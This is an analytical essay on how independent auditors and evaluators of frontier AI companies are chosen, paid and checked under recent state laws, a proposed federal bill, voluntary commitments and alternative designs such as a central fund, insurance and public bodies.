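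A bigger limitation is that companies help set the standard they are audited against. The law has each company write its own safety framework, including its capability thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements and followed that framework. A company whose framework promised a weak test could run that test and pass.

An auditor might be able to go further under the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The audit also covers this ban, so an auditor could ask whether a company's public summary matches its internal evidence. But the audit provisions don't assign anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

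*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the digital-rights group CDT, describes a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did.

### Optional verifiers in California

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The law doesn't require any company to hire an evaluator. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

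A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, again as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the assessment. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found.

The state will be able to suspend or remove a verifier for misrepresentations in its audit reports, conflicts of interest, or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. However, the law includes no routine way to discover bad work.

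A company might hire a verifier anyway because a court can consider the audit if somebody sues over harm from the company's AI. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under either version, only a favourable audit helps the company, so it has a reason to look for a lenient verifier. The final version weakens that incentive because a court can give a lenient verifier's opinion little weight.

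### A federal licence that verifiers could lose

The FRONTIER Act would go further than either state law, but it is only a bill. Its sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Its strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says each company would have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

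Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the company would still choose its verifier, but the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the company was to blame for not making that fix.

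This rule comes closest to punishing inaccuracy, but it mainly punishes verifiers for understating danger. A verifier can lose its licence for passing a dangerous model, but exaggerating a danger in good faith doesn't carry the same risk. Because a warning on file protects them, verifiers would have a reason to list every weakness they could think of.

The hope of keeping a client gives verifiers a reason to be lenient, and this incentive may well be stronger. A client can drop a strict verifier when the contract ends, but it could take years for anyone to discover that a lenient one was wrong. Even then, the mistake could be hard to prove, because the bill counts protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any model.

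Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's office is a single line in the bill's definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the office could face the same political pressure as CAISI. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit rules on AI developers, and the summary names Illinois's law as one target.

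### The White House deadline

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

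This is much sooner than Illinois's 2028 start date, but the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Those standards may determine part of what the auditors check. The companies hire the auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, it gives an auditor little protection against a client that dislikes its findings. Kalkar and colleagues warn that such an accord could weaken independent verification.

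### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to embed outside evaluators. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the offer Dario Amodei made on 12 September. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

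Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are useless without someone to explain them. Embedded evaluations are informative largely because the evaluators are close to the staff. As a compromise, embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and colleagues who have never worked in the company's offices could write the conclusions.

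The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the companies' interest and set out terms:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.
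- The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they publish something unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Many signatories lead organisations that evaluate AI and would get more work if companies agreed. Others, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have no such obvious stake. The letter lets companies choose their evaluators, but a company would find it harder to rely on one lenient evaluator if several were working at the same time.

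| | Who picks | Who pays | Who can hold back findings | Who checks accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's letter | The company | Left open, but never according to the findings | The company, for a limited time | Other evaluators at the same company |
| Illinois | The company | The company | The company can redact | No recheck in the audit provisions |
| California | The company, if it wants one | The company may | Left to the contract | The state can remove a verifier |
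| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list | The company may pay for the yearly compliance audit | The published compliance audit is redacted | The licensing office |

### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

The letter gives the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of more detailed terms, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. According to Adan and colleagues, its main requirements are that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and are free to choose what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

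After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on evaluators' ties to the AI industry, people involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard leaves large loopholes.

AEF-1's checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or a direct competitor, so somebody who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its November assessment of Anthropic, although elsewhere in the same report it disclosed one evaluator's job talks. Bak-Coleman also mentions a METR contributor who had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that covered it, and a researcher who had advised OpenAI and later helped Transluce evaluate one of its models. He argues that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have caught these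 ties. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. He doesn't show that any of the ties changed a finding.

AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but another gap is that it doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. It does require the evaluator to disclose any shares that a competitor holds.

In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that readers can't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. How the investment would affect Goodfire's findings is hard to guess, because Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire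 found OpenAI's models dangerous, but Goodfire has a reason to please OpenAI if it wants to be invited back.

Two American heart associations have a rule for writing treatment guidelines that might suit such cases. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could run tests at OpenAI while an evaluator with no ties to a rival decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

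Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares could lose money from a damaging report even if nobody at the evaluator owned any. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers report their funding sources, which would at least tell the government which donors to ask about. Other ties would be harder to cover with any checklist. In one of Bak-Coleman's invented examples, an evaluator has given his shares to his sister and worries that a harsh report would lose him a future job.

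### Whether strict rules would leave enough evaluators

The best argument for AEF-1's looser rules is that few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company in the last 48 months, a period that goes back almost to the release of ChatGPT, would rule out many of the people who know from experience how companies build and test current models.

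The broader an exclusion is, the fewer evaluators remain. Suppose 40 people can test models for biological danger, and 25 of them recently worked for one of five AI companies, five at each. If a rule bars them only from evaluating their former employer, each company still has 35 possible evaluators. If it also bars them from evaluating that employer's competitors, only 15 remain for all five companies.

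A shortage of experts is a reason not to exclude evaluators with ties to AI companies, but they should still disclose those ties. AEF-1 could adopt the 48-month disclosure rule from *PNAS* without excluding any evaluators. A standard could then reserve exclusion for the worst conflicts, such as a job offer that is still open.

### A central fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from AI companies altogether. The law would require the companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

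This proposal also has the most complete plan for checking accuracy. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, a hidden test could be a model with an ability that researchers had concealed.

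The precedents support only part of the plan. Kalkar and colleagues cite the board that oversees American financial auditors and the fees that drug companies pay for government reviews. But American public companies choose their own auditors, and drug companies run their own trials. The compulsory fees pay only for checking those audits and trials. Britain's financial regulator is a closer match, because it can appoint a reviewer and make the firm pay.

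A fund would give evaluators an incentive to please its administrator instead of the companies. If the administrator's budget grew whenever evaluators reported more danger, the whole system could become biased towards overstating danger. Fixing the fees several years ahead would reduce this risk. Two of the proposal's four authors also work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation organisation that could apply for the money.

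### Insurers

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would judge the risk and lose money if they got it wrong. In principle, this could discourage errors in both directions, because an insurer that underestimates a danger pays for the damage, while one that overestimates it charges too much and loses customers to a rival.

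The incentive works best for losses that are common and that the insurer can afford, but these evaluations deal with rare disasters that could cost more than it has. Suppose a disaster causing $100 billion of damage has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. Competition could push the premium towards that figure, which is a twentieth of the expected damage. The insurer would also have about a 98% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, so a good record would be weak evidence of good judgement.

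Insurers can also protect themselves by excluding rare disasters from their policies. They would then have no financial reason to test for the dangers that matter most. A law could ban such exclusions, but that might lead to overpricing. If an insurer can't tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, its expected loss could be anywhere from $500,000 to $50 million, and it will probably set a premium near the top of that range. If cover is compulsory and few insurers offer it, AI companies will have to pay that price.

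Insurers would need experts to assess the models and would probably hire them from the same small pool. They might also treat the results as trade secrets, in which case the public would see at most the premium. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, signed the Forum's letter and co-founded an AI insurance business.

### Public bodies

A government body could do the evaluations itself, as the European Commission now can. With a legal right to access the models, it wouldn't have to please the companies that make them.

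Taxes or compulsory fees could pay for the work, so no evaluator would have to compete for clients. But the political and budgetary pressures on AISI and CAISI would remain. Kalkar and colleagues also mention government salary caps, which make it much harder to hire people AI companies also want. A public body would therefore need someone to check its accuracy too, ideally another country's institute with its own access to the model.

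### What companies do with outside findings

Accurate findings can reduce harm only if someone acts on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that anyone does. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and picked out 211 findings of possible safety hazards in identifiable models or companies, 179 of which they judged to be significant risks. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

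The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The study counted a company as not responding if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies may prefer not to give credit because it would confirm that they had released a model with a serious flaw. They may also have ignored some findings that were wrong, and the study's figures don't distinguish those cases from neglect. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, so he already supported stronger outside evaluation.

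Even so, outsiders can confirm a specific response to only 25 of the 179 findings, and the new state laws may not raise that share much. In Illinois, auditors must recommend improvements where a company has broken the rules, but the audit provisions don't require the company to respond publicly to each one. SB 813 doesn't require a response at all. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving a company a fixed period to correct a problem or dispute it with reasons, after which the evaluator would retest the model. Unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. Each retest or documented dispute would also help with calibration by giving outsiders some evidence of whether the original finding was right.
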